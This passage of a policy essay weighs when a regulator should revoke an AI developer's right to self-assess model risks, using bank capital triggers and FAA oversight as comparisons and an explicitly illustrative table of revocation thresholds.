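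The capital trigger probably went off too late. Only 30 of the 569 banks that set it off had recovered by the end of GAO's study, and some of those may have recovered because of it. A trigger with so few false alarms usually goes off when little doubt is left, which makes sense only if a false alarm does much more harm than a late one.

Nobody knows *F* or *M* for AI, so every figure in the table is invented. A catastrophe is assumed to cost $100 billion, and the extra chance of it from relying on one unsound assessment varies. *F* is either $200 million, the developer's loss in earlier examples, or $20 million, which might be realistic if an outside team could take over the testing within days.

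| Extra chance of catastrophe | *M* | Threshold if *F* is $200 million | Threshold if *F* is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 95% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 67% | 17% |
| 1 in 500 | $200 million | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 17% | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | $2 billion | 9% | 1% |

Well-informed people disagree about the first column by more than the whole range shown. Two people could accept the formula and every fact about the developer, yet one who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would want near certainty before revoking, while one who thinks it is 1 in 50 would revoke on a suspicion. People also disagree about *F*, because a delayed model might have helped to cure a disease, or a less careful rival might gain from the delay.

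A very low threshold can rule out self-assessment altogether. In the earlier example, a fifth of all assessments were unsound, so a regulator with a 10 percent threshold should not rely on any developer's assessment, even before anything has gone wrong. If *M* is nine times *F* and unsound assessments are that common, this supports independent testing of every developer rather than a sensitive trigger.

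It is easier to change *F* than to agree on *M*. A wrongful revocation does less harm when the regulator has a competent substitute ready, so the regulator can justify acting on less evidence. The FAA was in this position because it had its own inspectors. A bank supervisor is never in this position at the last stage of prompt corrective action, because closing a bank wipes out its shareholders and nobody can reopen it a month later.

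### What carries over to AI

Prompt corrective action depends on a capital ratio that thousands of banks report every quarter in the same form. Researchers were able to discover that this ratio changed too late because they had hundreds of bank failures to study. AI has no equivalent ratio, and a regulator would have few cases to learn from. If five developers each released four important models a year and a fifth of the assessments were unsound, there would be 40 unsound assessments in a decade, compared with about 550 bank failures in the data of Correia and colleagues. Most of the 40 might never be discovered. A legislature that chose the wrong threshold for AI could therefore take a long time to find out.

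The evidence for the banking rule also comes mainly from small and medium-sized banks. In 2008 the government protected Citibank against losses instead of closing it, and some officials told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely to receive help or extra time. Frontier developers are few and prominent, so they resemble Citibank more than a community bank, and the government may be just as tempted to make an exception for them.

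A capital ratio measures a bank's condition, whereas revocation depends on whether a developer can be trusted to assess its own risks. Supervisors' approval of banks' internal risk models is a closer comparison. But a revocation trigger could easily share the capital rule's main weakness, lateness. A trigger that waits for deaths or a confirmed theft of model weights would be as objective as a capital ratio and might be just as late. Missed repair deadlines and alarms that nobody followed up are more like the bad loans of 2007, because they appear while there is still time to act.

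The delays over Silicon Valley Bank would also be easy to repeat. Officials knew about the bank's problems for years, but nothing required them to act by a certain date. GAO has asked the Federal Reserve for clearer, measurable criteria for moving from concern to action. Examiners would still decide what counts as a concern, but they would have less discretion over whether to act on it.

Aviation's lesson about restoring a permission applies only partly to AI. Boeing builds dozens of aircraft a month, and inspectors can compare each one with an approved design. An AI model is more like the design itself, because one mistaken assessment affects every copy. Alternating between the developer's assessments and the government's would also take far too long with four models a year. But a regulator can have both sides assess identical copies of a model at the same time, each filing its results before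 seeing the other's, which the FAA could not easily do with an aircraft. A developer that had lost its permission could earn it back this way, and each model would give a direct comparison on every test both sides ran.
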